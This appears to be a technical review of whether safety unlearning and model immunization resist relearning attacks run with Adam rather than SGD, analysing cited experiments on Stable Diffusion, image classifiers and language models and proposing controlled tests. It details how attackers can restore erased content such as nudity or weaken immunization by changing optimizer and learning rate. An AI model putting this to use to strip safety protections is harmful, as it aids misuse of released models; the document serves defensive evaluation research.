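The appendix is closer to what the numbers support. Tran and Woo give one score per version, with no measure of how much it would vary across random seeds. All six modified versions relearned faster than the base method, but this is weaker evidence than six independent comparisons would be, because the six share only two base scores. If the scores within each group differed only by chance, the base method would still have the longest delay in both groups one time in sixteen.

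The effect sizes are also erratic. With SalUn, ascent and noise shortened the delay by 6.6 and 5.0 points separately but by 23.9 points together. With ESD, they shortened it by 11.4 and 14.0 points separately but by 20.9 points together. The two additions could interact differently with each method, but random variation could also produce this pattern.

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the likely variation. Immunization changes a model before release so that later training on a harmful task is slow or fails. The researchers fine-tuned protected and unprotected copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to imitate artists' styles, and measured protection as the percentage by which the protected copy fell short of the unprotected one. In their standard attack, the standard deviation of this percentage ranged from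 0.06 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the artist and the defence. This is a different measure, but it suggests caution about differences of 1% to 5% between single runs.

The way the delay was scored might also partly explain the small spread. The definition of relearning convergence delay subtracts the lowest achievable error, but in the classification tests Tran and Woo summed the errors without subtracting anything. If they did the same here, and part of the error never disappeared, every score would include the same large constant. If that constant were 500, subtracting it would leave highest and lowest delays of 38.0 and 6.5, nearly a sixfold difference. They don't report the number of relearning steps or the final error, either of which would help to rule this out.

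### What changed besides the optimizer

The classification and image-generation tests differ in almost every respect.

| | Tests with SGD | Test with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet50 or vision transformer | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| Task | Labelling images | Generating images from prompts |
| Material to forget | 30% or 50% of the training data | One concept |
| Tran and Woo's method | Used on its own | Added to ESD or SalUn |
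| What the attacker trains on | Correct labels | The original model's predictions |
| Error measure | Share of wrong answers | Squared error of noise predictions |
| Learning rates | 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Retrained model for comparison | Yes | No |

Any of these differences could have affected the result. The most serious problem is that Tran and Woo tested no unlearned model with both optimizers, so they could not have observed a ranking change when only the optimizer changed. Part of the apparent reversal may not be real. SalUn had a longer delay than their own method under SGD too, so its longer delay under Adam is roughly what the SGD results would predict. ESD was not included in the classification tests, so it has no SGD score to compare.

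The two additions, noise and gradient ascent, offer a somewhat better comparison because Tran and Woo tested both on the classifiers and on the image generator. On the classifiers, the delay from noise was almost three times as long as the delay from gradient ascent. On the image generator, the two were within 0.5% of each other. Noise lost its advantage there, but the cause could have been the smaller dose of noise and not the optimizer. The mixing had the same strength per step, α = 0.9999, as in the CIFAR tests, but unlearning the image generator took only 1,000 steps. If nothing had rebuilt the original weights, the mixing would have left them at about 90% of their size. On CIFAR with 30% of the data removed, 100 epochs would amount to about 27,000 steps, and the same mixing would have left only about 6%.

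It is also hard to tell what a good score would be, because the eight versions were not compared with a Stable Diffusion model trained from scratch without nude images. Training one would be very expensive. It might also have scored about 530, which would mean all eight versions had unlearned nudity well, or it might have scored 5,000, which would mean they had all failed.

Finally, testing at a single learning rate can hide differences between methods, as the lowest rate did in the SGD tests on forgotten classes. The attack on Stable Diffusion was probably not too weak, since it restored the original model's images, but a different learning rate might have separated the methods more clearly or changed their ranking.

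### Other tests on unlearned image generators

Very few published tests seem to vary the optimizer on an unlearned image generator. The clearest example is *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, by Li, Gu and colleagues (2025). Their method, ResAlign, removes sexual content from Stable Diffusion 1.4 while simulating later fine-tuning, so that the content is less likely to return. They fine-tuned the resulting model on two harmless image collections, DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB, using three optimizers. They then generated images from sexual I2P prompts and measured how many a nudity detector flagged.

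| Fine-tuning of the ResAlign model | DreamBench++ | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| SGD | 0.04% | 1.18% |
| Adam | 0.14% | 6.87% |
| AdamW | 0.26% | 4.78% |

The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 36.0%, so ResAlign resisted all three optimizers fairly well. The rates on DreamBench++ are too low to compare, but on DiffusionDB, nearly six times as much nudity returned under Adam as under SGD.

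This is suggestive, but SGD may have changed the model less. The learning rate was apparently 10⁻⁵ in every case, and at the same rate SGD takes much smaller steps than Adam wherever the gradients are small. The comparison does not measure how well the model learned the new images with each optimizer, which would show whether the amounts of training were similar.

It also covers only ResAlign, whose simulated fine-tuning had included both SGD and Adam. A method designed with only gradient descent in mind might or might not do much worse under Adam. The results also seem slightly inconsistent. Li, Gu and colleagues say that the optimizer comparison used LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model, while their main experiment trained all the parameters. But the Adam results for DiffusionDB are identical in the two experiments, while those for DreamBench++ differ (0.14% in one and 1.86% in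 the other).

Their main experiment is evidence against the idea that Adam makes all unlearning methods equally weak. It probably used Adam, given the identical figure. After fine-tuning on DiffusionDB, the detector flagged 22.1% of images from the model unlearned with ESD, 29.8% with AdvUnlearn, and 6.9% with ResAlign. AdvUnlearn did better than ESD before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on DreamBench++, but worse after DiffusionDB. Since changing the harmless training images can reverse a ranking, changing the optimizer plausibly could too.

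But harmless fine-tuning is a weak form of relearning, since nothing in the data pushes the model towards nudity. Li, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that perfect resistance to harmful data may be impossible, because an attacker can teach the content as a new task. When they tested mixtures of harmless and harmful images, ResAlign again recovered less than the other methods, but they compared optimizers only on harmless images.

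Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) varied the fine-tuning method instead of the optimizer. In *Erased but Recoverable*, they found that erased concepts can return after fine-tuning with LoRA, DreamBooth (which teaches a model a new subject from a few images) or Custom Diffusion (which updates only selected parameters). Across several erasure methods, the outputs of certain attention heads (the components that relate parts of the input to one another) ended up closer to the original model's than those of other heads. An optimizer comparison should therefore train the same parameters with each optimizer, since the choice of parameters could also affect the result.

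### How to isolate the optimizer

Li, Wang and colleagues provide a good template, although they changed the optimizer only on image classifiers. On Stable Diffusion, they varied the learning rate and the size of the LoRA add-on. They changed one attacker setting at a time and made the same change when fine-tuning an unprotected model. For example, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ cut the protection that a defence called IMMA gave Thomas Kinkade's style from 18.4% to 0.8%. The unprotected model imitated the style about equally well at both rates, so the higher rate had specifically weakened the defence rather than making all fine-tuning more effective.

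The same control is essential for Adam, which may speed up the relearning of forgotten data simply because it speeds up learning in general. For unlearning, the natural control is a retrained model. The older index, which divides the unlearned model's relearning time by the retrained model's, would therefore be useful, provided that both times come from the same optimizer. Suppose a retrained model needs 1,000 steps under SGD and 100 under Adam. If unlearned model A needs 800 and 80, its ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so the unlearning has held up equally well even though the attack is ten times as fast under Adam. If unlearned model B needs 900 and 30, its ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Model B looked better than model A under SGD, but most of its resistance was specific to SGD.

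Each attack should start from the same saved weights and use the same data, batches, loss and number of steps. The learning rate should be tuned separately for each optimizer, because a single rate would almost certainly handicap one of them. The experimenter should try a range of rates for each and report all the results, including the best one the attacker could get. Repeating both the unlearning and the relearning with several random seeds would also help, since random variation in either could cause a difference of a few percent.

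The outcome measured should matter to an attacker, such as the number of steps before an image generator's nudity score reaches half of the original model's. Publishing the whole recovery curve as well would show what produced a high delay score.

For Stable Diffusion, the hardest part would be producing the retrained model. SGD might also be too slow, as Tran and Woo's remark about gradient descent implies, though Li, Gu and colleagues did run it. Using a smaller diffusion model, trained once with the forget set and once without, would make both problems easier.

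Repeating the relearning runs on the classifiers would take even less work, because Tran and Woo have already trained the retrained and unlearned models. Using Adam at several learning rates would show directly whether the ranking they found under SGD still holds.

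## Why can Adam move quickly where gradient descent is slow?

Gradient descent takes small steps wherever the slope is gentle, even when it is far from the minimum. Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so it can cut the number of steps by a factor of 25 or more on a loss that is steep in some parameters and nearly flat in others. The advantage is largest when the steep and flat directions line up with individual parameters. Sharper curvature still slows Adam down, but much less than it slows gradient descent.

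Almost all the evidence for these mechanisms comes from toy problems and ordinary training. They could also speed up relearning, but very few experiments on unlearned models can distinguish between them.

### A valley with a condition number of 1,000

Suppose the loss is ½(1000x² + y²) and training starts at x = y = 1, where the gradient is 1,000 for x and 1 for y. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/1000 brings x to zero in one step. But y shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so it takes about 2,300 steps to reach 0.1.

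A simple model of Adam moves every parameter by a fixed amount at each step, say 0.01, in whichever direction lowers the loss. Researchers call this sign descent because it uses only the sign of each gradient. It brings both x and y to 0.1 in 90 steps.

Gradient descent lowers the loss faster than sign descent at first. It cuts the loss from 500.5 to about 0.5 in its first step, while sign descent still has a loss of about 5 after 90 steps. If a forgotten ability depended mostly on x, gradient descent would recover it sooner. Adam's advantage matters when the ability depends on the flat direction.

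Sign descent also cannot settle at the bottom. Once x is within 0.01 of zero, each step carries it across to the other side, and this jitter can raise the loss by as much as 0.05. To get closer, the attacker must shrink the step. *Why Transformers Need Adam* cites a proof that Adam without momentum can also cycle forever around the minimum of ½w² if its learning rate stays constant. In the paper's own tests, it quickly came close to the minimum and then bounced away.

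If the steep curvature rises from 1,000 to a million, gradient descent needs a learning rate of one millionth, and y takes about 2.3 million steps to reach 0.1. For sign descent with step size s, the jitter loss is at most ½ × 1,000,000 × s². Keeping it at 0.05 requires steps of about 0.0003, so y takes about 2,800 steps. A thousandfold increase in curvature therefore slows gradient descent a thousandfold but sign descent only about 32-fold (the square root of a thousand), so Adam reduces this kind of slowdown but does not eliminate it.

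The attacker could do better still by starting with a step size of 0.01 and then switching to 0.0003. This would take about 130 steps in all, with a jitter loss of up to 50 along the way. The jitter is harmless here because x and y don't affect each other, but in a neural network, jitter this large might destroy other abilities or derail the training.

Plain gradient descent is also a weak baseline. With ideally tuned momentum, gradient descent would bring both x and y within 0.1 of zero in about 120 steps in the original valley. Podorozhny (2026) notes in *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* that momentum can at best make the number of steps grow with the square root of the condition number instead of the condition number itself. An unlearned model that resists plain gradient descent for 2,300 steps might therefore relearn quickly under SGD with momentum, even without Adam.

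### Small gradients can look like resistance

Dividing the original loss by 100 reduces the curvatures to 10 and 0.01 and makes every gradient a hundred times smaller, but the condition number is still 1,000. At the old learning rate of 1/1000, gradient descent now needs about 230,000 steps to bring y to 0.1. The attacker can reduce this to about 2,300 again by raising the rate to 0.1. Sign descent still needs 90 steps, without any adjustment.

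Adam's steps barely change as gradients shrink, until the gradients become comparable to ε (10⁻⁸ by default). A steady gradient of 10⁻⁶ still produces 99% of a full step, but one of 10⁻¹⁰ produces only about 1%.

An unlearned model with unusually small gradients could seem very resistant in a test that uses SGD at one fixed learning rate. An attacker could overcome this resistance by raising the rate, which Adam in effect does automatically. If Adam relearns faster than SGD in such a test, the cause may be unrelated to curvature.

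### What happens when the valley is rotated

Adam's advantage in the valley depends on the steep direction being x and the flat direction being y. If the valley is instead at 45 degrees to both axes, and training starts one unit up the wall and one unit along the floor, the gradient is about 706 for one parameter and 708 for the other. The steep direction determines the sign of both, and the flat direction accounts only for the small difference between them.

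Adam's first step moves both parameters by the same amount, which takes it straight down the wall but no further along the floor. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 then bounces from wall to wall. It advances along the floor only when its distance from the centre line is less than a thousandth of the distance it still has to go. To land that close regularly, its steps would have to shrink to about 0.2% of the remaining distance. Gradient descent covers 0.1% per step whichever way the valley points, so Adam loses most of its advantage.

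Podorozhny shows algebraically why the direction matters. Let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are Adam's denominators, √v̂ₜ + ε. Without momentum, Adam's update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η D⁻¹ gₜ

If D changes slowly, this is the same as ordinary gradient descent after stretching each axis by the square root of its entry in D. In the stretched coordinates, the Hessian H becomes

D^(−1/2) H D^(−1/2)

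and Adam's speed depends on the condition number of this matrix. This is diagonal preconditioning, which can stretch the axes but cannot turn them. In the aligned valley, the entries of D at the starting point are 1,000 and 1, so the condition number falls from 1,000 to 1. In the rotated valley, they are 706 and 708, and the condition number stays at about 1,000.

No other choice of D would help much. A 1969 theorem by van der Sluis, which Podorozhny cites, implies that no stretching of the axes can bring the rotated valley's condition number below 500. This bound weakens as more parameters interact, so it is far less informative for a large network.

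Podorozhny also measured the effect on small neural networks trained to represent a single image or 3D shape, and on a mathematical test function with strongly coupled coordinates. The last column gives the share of the Hessian's squared entries that lie on its diagonal, which is 1 when the directions of curvature line up exactly with the parameters.

| Problem | Original condition number | After Adam's rescaling | Reduction | Diagonal share |
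|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINER, image | 54,000 | 61 | 887× | 0.98 |
| SIREN, shape | 8,900 | 24 | 372× | 0.06 |
| WIRE, image | 120,000 | 840 | 143× | 0.65 |
| SIREN, image | 1,600 | 99 | 16× | 0.09 |
| Coupled test function | 2,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 1.3× | 0.02 |

Adam's rescaling helped all four networks and hardly changed the test function, as the valley example would predict. But the diagonal share, which measures how much of a Hessian lies on its diagonal, does not closely track the size of the reduction. It was only 0.06 for the SIREN shape network, which had the second-largest reduction in the table. The diagonal share would therefore not reliably predict how well Adam attacks an unlearned model.

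Even a low condition number did not guarantee success. The FINER network had the largest reduction, but Adam stalled at a saddle point, where the gradient is close to zero although the loss still curves downward in some directions. After a million steps, Adam's image was accurate to 78.2 decibels. An optimizer that exploits downward curvature reached 133.5 decibels, though it took about four times as long. Podorozhny used the full data at every step, so there was no random noise to push Adam off the saddle, whereas a relearning attack with small batches would have some.

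### Rotating real networks

Researchers have also tested rotation on neural networks with up to about 125 million parameters. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues rotated each gradient, let Adam calculate its update in the rotated coordinates, and then rotated the update back. This slowed training by 16% for the language model GPT-2 and by 96% for a small vision transformer, but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) also reports that Adam trained a rotated GPT-2 significantly worse.

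*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) describes a cleaner test on a small matrix-fitting problem, using changes of coordinates that leave the loss the same. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs affected Adam only by rounding error. General rotations changed its parameters by up to 91% over the first 40 steps and the fitted matrix by about a third. Gradient descent was unaffected in both cases.

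A 16% slowdown is much milder than the loss of a 25-fold advantage in the valley, perhaps partly because rotation leaves some of Adam's behaviour intact. Maes and colleagues found that after a random rotation, the second moments of different parameters became more alike, so Adam gave them more similar learning rates. Adam would still have adjusted the overall step when all the gradients grew or shrank together, and that adjustment may account for much of its speed.

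The usual coordinates are not ideal for Adam. When Maes and colleagues rotated only the weights leading into the same neuron, training was no worse. When they chose the rotation from the main directions of each layer's gradient matrix, GPT-2 trained faster than without any rotation. They also checked three mathematical assumptions that might explain why Adam works better in some coordinates, but none fully matched the results. One common assumption is a limit on the gradient's largest entry. Random rotation lowered that limit from 0.883 to 0.015, which should have helped Adam, but training got slower.

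### Blocks with different curvature

Adam may not need every parameter to line up with a direction of curvature if whole groups of parameters differ enough in curvature. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks, which SGD trains about as well as Adam, with transformers, which SGD trains much worse than Adam. The overall distribution of curvatures was similar in both. But curvatures were very different between blocks of the transformers, such as the embedding layer and the different parts of attention, while they were similar between blocks of the convolutional networks.

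To test whether this could cause the gap, they built quadratic losses with nine curvatures and arranged the same nine numbers in two ways:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4,998, 4,999, 5,000 | Gradient descent much slower than Adam |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4,998 | 2, 100, 4,999 | 3, 101, 5,000 | Similar speed |

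Both losses have a condition number of 5,000, so the condition number cannot explain the difference. This is a problem for any unlearning method that aims only to raise the condition number, because two unlearned models could have the same condition number on the forget set and still differ greatly in how much Adam speeds up the attack.

The accompanying theorem covers a version of Adam without momentum that keeps its initial second moments throughout. On a quadratic loss with separate blocks, the number of steps it needs is at most proportional to

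r × (largest condition number within any one block)

where r depends on the starting gradients. Gradient descent can need a number proportional to the condition number of the whole loss. When the blocks differ, each block's own condition number is close to 1. In about two thirds of 1,000 simulated starts, r was no more than 1,000, which makes Adam's bound about a fifth of 5,000.

Within each block, however, Adam's rescaling made the condition number worse, by an average of 7 to 19 times. Its advantage came from giving different blocks different learning rates, not from choosing good rates for individual parameters. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a thesis summary by the first author of the earlier paper, supports this with an optimizer called Adam-mini. Adam-mini uses one learning rate for each row of most weight matrices and one for each attention head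 in the query and key matrices, and it performs as well as Adam or better.

Zhang also finds that Adam does worse than gradient descent on random quadratic losses in which nearly all the parameters interact. Adam does better as the Hessian gets closer to diagonal. It is still unclear why Adam has little advantage on convolutional networks, because nobody on the project has checked whether their Hessians split into blocks as those of transformers do.

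*Towards Quantifying the Preconditioning Effect of Adam* (Das, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a more precise account for quadratic losses. If the directions of curvature line up with the parameters, a slightly modified Adam without momentum needs a number of steps roughly proportional to the condition number or the number of parameters, whichever is smaller.

The rescaled condition number depends on the number of parameters because of the starting point. On an aligned quadratic loss, each parameter's gradient is its curvature times its distance from the minimum, so dividing the curvature by the gradient leaves one over the distance. The rescaled condition number is therefore the largest starting distance divided by the smallest. With a million random starting distances, the largest is typically about a million times the smallest.

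Das and colleagues' results give little reason to expect Adam to be faster than gradient descent on large networks. If parameters interact only weakly, their bound for Adam beats gradient descent when the number of parameters is below roughly the cube root of the condition number. For a condition number of a million, that is about 100 parameters. If parameters interact strongly, Adam can be slower than gradient descent, and their experiments confirmed this. Adam's success on models with billions of parameters must depend on some more specific structure, and blocks are a plausible candidate.

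Relearning may offer Adam less of an advantage than pretraining does. Zhang and colleagues scored how much curvature differed between blocks, and the score for GPT-2 was 83.2 at the start of training but only 18.8 when they fine-tuned a pretrained copy. In fine-tuning, SGD was still slower than Adam but reached a similar final loss. A relearning attack is also fine-tuning, so Adam's advantage might be similarly modest. But unlearning may change the blocks' curvatures, and these experiments did not include an unlearned model.

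### Why Adam is not Newton's method

At the start of the aligned valley, Adam moves in the same direction as Newton's method, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. Newton's method divides the gradients, 1,000 and 1, by the curvatures, also 1,000 and 1, so it moves both parameters by 1 and reaches the minimum in one step. Adam also moves both parameters by equal amounts, but the amounts are much smaller. This similarity can make Adam look like a version of Newton's method that takes less computation.

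Adam no longer resembles Newton's method if training starts at x = 1 and y = 0.01. Newton's method moves x by 1 and y by 0.01, and again reaches the minimum. Adam's first step still moves both by the same amount. With steps of 0.01, y reaches 0 after one step, while x takes a hundred. Newton's method also reaches the minimum of the rotated valley in one step, because it uses the whole Hessian.

*How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026) concludes that sign descent is probably a better model of Adam than natural gradient descent, which rescales the gradient according to how much each parameter change affects the model's predictions. The paper found a large mismatch between Adam and natural gradient descent in neural networks, even though Adam reduced the loss faster than all the alternatives tested. Das and colleagues also call the approximation to natural gradient descent a weak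 motivation for Adam.

*Clarifying Shampoo* (2026) makes the connection exact by writing Adam's step, apart from the learning rate and ε, as

sign(m) × 1 / √(1 + (v − m²)/m²)

Here m and v are Adam's two running averages, and v − m² measures how much the gradient has been varying. If the gradient has not varied, Adam takes a full sign-descent step. If the gradient's standard deviation equals its average, the step is 71% as large, and if it is ten times the average, the step is about 10% as large. The same shrinkage should dampen the jitter in the valley.

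*Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) removed the noise from transformer training by using the whole dataset at every step. The gap between SGD and Adam stayed as large or grew. Sign descent came close to Adam in these runs, but it did poorly with small batches. Relearning attacks often use small batches, so sign descent may be a less accurate model of Adam in those attacks.

Noise could also give Adam an advantage. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (2026) proves that dividing by the second moment gives tighter limits on how badly an unlucky run can go. *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression* (2026) finds that sign descent benefits more from extra computation than SGD does when noise is the bottleneck. It conjectures that Adam follows the same scaling law, and its experiments with Adam fit the conjecture well.

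Adam may also reach a different solution than gradient descent. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (2025) describes earlier results on data that a straight line or plane can separate into two classes. Both optimizers find a boundary with the widest possible margin, but under different definitions of margin, so the boundaries can differ. If something similar happens in relearning, the choice of optimizer could affect which parts of the unlearned material come back, as well as how quickly.

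### The worst-case objection

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, think adaptive methods make less difference in principle. They study how to make openly released models hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes. They leave adaptive methods out of their main analysis because, they argue, their worst-case rates are no better than those of Nesterov's accelerated gradient method and "still depend on L", the smoothness constant, which is at least as large as the largest curvature.

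For a convex loss, Nesterov's method is guaranteed to get within ε of the minimum (here ε is a chosen error, not Adam's constant) in about this many steps:

√(2L × (distance to the minimum)² / ε)

In the original valley, the squared distance is 2. An error of 0.05 is guaranteed within about 280 steps when the largest curvature is 1,000, and within about 8,900 when it is a million. Sign descent has the same 32-fold increase, so the valley supports Rosati and colleagues' main point that an optimizer can ignore the gradient's size and still be slow when the largest curvature is high enough.

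But a worst-case rate has to cover every loss with the same limit on curvature, including those with valleys that point in the worst direction for Adam. A particular unlearned model may be much easier for Adam to train. As with Tran and Woo's bound, a weaker guarantee does not prove that the model will relearn slowly. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* also cites work that measures smoothness coordinate by coordinate and finds a difference between adaptive methods and SGD that the usual measure of L does not capture.

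Rosati and colleagues report that moderate increases in curvature can speed up adaptive optimizers, and they rely on increases large enough to make training diverge.

### Which explanations apply to unlearned models?

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) provide the most informative comparison on unlearned models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They unlearned part of TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, from a language model with about a billion parameters. They used three methods. RMU disrupts the model's internal representations of the forget set, NPO trains the model away from the forgotten answers, and FRP, their own method, deletes weights that matter mainly for the forget set. They then trained each unlearned model for one epoch on a mixture of forget-set and retain-set examples.

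The table shows how much of the forgotten text each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | Retrained model | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| SGD, learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| SGD with momentum, 10⁻⁴ | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Adagrad, 10⁻⁴ | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁴ | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
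| AdamW, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| AdamW, 10⁻⁵ | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |

SGD recovered almost nothing, while Adagrad, an older adaptive optimizer, recovered a great deal from the RMU model. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attacker's optimizer matters more than the learning rate, but they compared the optimizers at only one rate, 10⁻⁴. That rate may have been far too low for SGD, and it was too high for AdamW, which badly damaged the models' general performance.

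The results fit a simpler explanation, that step size matters most. Adagrad divides by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so its steps shrink during training. Although it started with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, its score for every model in the table falls between those of AdamW at 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. SGD might have caught up at a higher learning rate, in which case Adam's automatic adjustment to small gradients would explain most of the difference. If well-tuned SGD had still remained far behind, curvature would be a more likely cause.

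Other evaluations usually fix the optimizer. For example, *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* used AdamW at 10⁻⁵ for every attack. This setup compares unlearning methods against one attacker, but it cannot show why AdamW is effective.

No published experiment seems to have separated the main explanations on unlearned models, although the tests would be fairly simple:

| Possible reason for Adam's speed | Test on an unlearned model |
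|---|---|
| It adjusts to small gradients | Tune the learning rate of SGD and see whether the gap closes |
| Curvature lines up with individual parameters | Rotate the gradients, as Maes and colleagues did, and see whether Adam slows down |
| Blocks differ in curvature | Attack with one learning rate per block, as in Adam-mini |
| It copes better with noise | Use the whole relearning set at every step and see whether the gap shrinks |

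The last test should take especially little compute, since relearning sets are often small. The block test may be the hardest to interpret, because unlearning could change the structure that makes blocks useful. Zhang shows that in a network with one hidden layer, the interactions between layers grow as the loss rises further above its minimum. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set, so Adam's rescaling might work less well at the start of relearning than later.

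Tran and Woo's classifiers would also suit these tests because they include a ResNet50 and a vision transformer. If differences between blocks or alignment with the parameters explain Adam's speed, switching from tuned SGD to tuned Adam should speed up relearning much more in the vision transformer than in the ResNet50. A similar speed-up in both would suggest another cause.

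## Do defences that reshape the loss surface hold against Adam?

These defences hold only partly against Adam. One raises the condition number of the harmful task, and it lost between 31% and 83% of its protection when attackers switched from SGD to Adam. Another also makes the harmful task's gradients small, and it resisted short AdamW attacks but failed against longer ones. A third raises the largest curvature enough to make AdamW diverge, but at weaker settings it can make AdamW faster.

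All three are forms of model immunization, which aims to make a harmful task hard to learn, whether or not the model has learned it before. They can also protect an unlearned model, and researchers have tested two of them against relearning.

### Raising the condition number of the harmful task

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, assume that the attacker trains a linear probe. This attacker leaves most of the network unchanged, uses it to turn each input into a list of numbers called features, and trains only a final layer that predicts labels from the features. If the features are a linear function of the inputs and the attacker minimizes the squared error, the Hessian for the final layer is

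H = θᵀ K θ

Here θ is the matrix that turns inputs into features, and K = XᵀX measures how the inputs of the harmful task vary together, where each row of X is one input.

This formula does not include the weights that the attacker trains, so the curvature stays the same throughout the attack. The defender can still change it in advance, because the defender controls θ. In Tran and Woo's theorem, by contrast, the defender and attacker change the same weights.

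Suppose the harmful inputs produce two uncorrelated features that vary equally, so the condition number is 1. If the defender multiplies the first feature by 10 and divides the second by 10, the curvatures become 100 and 0.01, and the condition number rises to 10,000. The final layer can still reach the same accuracy, but gradient descent takes far longer to learn a large enough weight for the second feature.

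The model should also remain easy to train on its original task. If the inputs of both tasks vary most and least in the same directions, no choice of θ can make one task hard to train and the other easy.

Zheng and colleagues train θ on the original task with two extra penalties. One lowers the original task's condition number. The other raises the harmful task's:

penalty = 1 / (½ × mean of σᵢ² − ½ × σ_min²)

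The σᵢ are the singular values of H, which here are its curvatures. The penalty is small when the average squared curvature is far above the smallest one. Zheng and colleagues prove that a small enough gradient step on either penalty moves the condition number in the intended direction. They prove this for each penalty separately, and the guarantee may fail when a defender combines both with the ordinary training loss.

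On a linear model of house prices, the method raised the harmful task's condition number 19-fold and cut the original task's by about the same factor. The effects were mostly smaller on neural networks pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, which Zheng and colleagues immunized against recognizing car models (Stanford Cars) or the country where a photo was taken (Country211).

| Network and harmful task | Harmful task's condition number | ImageNet's condition number | ImageNet accuracy |
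|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Stanford Cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet18, Country211 | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, Stanford Cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, Country211 | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

For the ResNet18 on Stanford Cars, the upper bound on the length of a gradient-descent attack would rise by a factor of 2.4, for example from 100 steps to 240. A patient attacker could easily accept that, and the defence also lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by almost six points.

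The attacker in these experiments used gradient descent. On the house-price data, Zheng and colleagues chose the step size that lowered the loss most at each step, because an arbitrary step size would hide the effect of the condition number. They used Adam to immunize their linear models, but not to attack them.

Their theory does not predict how fast Adam will be. Rotating the features doesn't change the singular values of H, so the two penalties are the same whether the valley is aligned with the attacker's parameters or rotated. Adam is fast in an aligned valley but may be slow in a rotated one. Only an experiment can show which case an immunized network resembles.

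### What an attacker gains from Adam

In their study of four immunization methods, Li, Wang and colleagues took a ResNet18 immunized with Zheng and colleagues' method and trained probes on four harmful tasks, first with SGD and then with Adam. The table shows average accuracy over five checkpoints between epochs 10 and 50. Protection is the percentage by which the immunized model's accuracy fell below that of an unprotected model trained with the same optimizer.

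| Harmful task | SGD, unprotected | SGD, immunized | Adam, unprotected | Adam, immunized | Protection under SGD | Protection under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 28.3% | 22.7% | 35.6% | 30.4% | 21.0% | 14.5% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 47.7% | 45.5% | 49.6% | 48.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Flowers-102 | 75.2% | 71.2% | 78.6% | 77.8% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| VMMRdb-196 (vehicles) | 11.7% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 15.6% | 35.6% | 10.1% |

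Protection fell on all four tasks. The drops on Flowers-102 and VMMRdb-196 are far larger than the variation between random seeds. The drops on Stanford Cars and Food-101 are only about one standard deviation of the SGD result, so they are less certain.

The SGD probe already used the best learning rate for each task, so Adam is unlikely to have done better merely because SGD's steps were too small. Adam's rescaling of individual parameters probably undid some of the added curvature. In Chen and colleagues' tests on unlearned language models, however, overly small SGD steps could explain much of the gap.

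But Adam also trained the unprotected models better, and the protection score partly reflects this. On Stanford Cars, the immunized model trailed the unprotected one by 5.6 percentage points under SGD and 5.2 under Adam, so the score fell mainly because both accuracies were higher. On Flowers-102, however, the gap shrank from 4.0 points to 0.7.

An attacker would care more about the final accuracy than about the gap. On every task, the immunized model attacked with Adam was more accurate than the unprotected model trained with SGD. A developer who tested only SGD attacks would therefore underestimate the accuracy an attacker could reach with the immunized model.

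The protection was also partly temporary. By epoch 50 of the SGD attack on Flowers-102, the immunized model was slightly more accurate than the unprotected one (78.7% compared with 78.1%). On Stanford Cars and VMMRdb-196, it was still about four or five percentage points behind.

### Other mismatches between the defender and the attacker

Other settings sometimes mattered more than the optimizer. Li, Wang and colleagues also tested Zheng and colleagues' method with two changes to the data, keeping SGD as the optimizer. In one, the attacker slightly altered the training images to spread their features over more directions. In the other, the defender had no real images of the harmful task and immunized the model with synthetic ones. The table shows how much protection remained.

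| Harmful task | Standard SGD attack | Adam | Altered images | Defender used synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 21.0% | 14.5% | −2.3% | 6.7% |
| Food-101 | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.5% | – |
| Flowers-102 | 5.6% | 0.9% | −1.4% | −5.0% |
| VMMRdb-196 | 35.6% | 10.1% | 26.6% | 6.5% |

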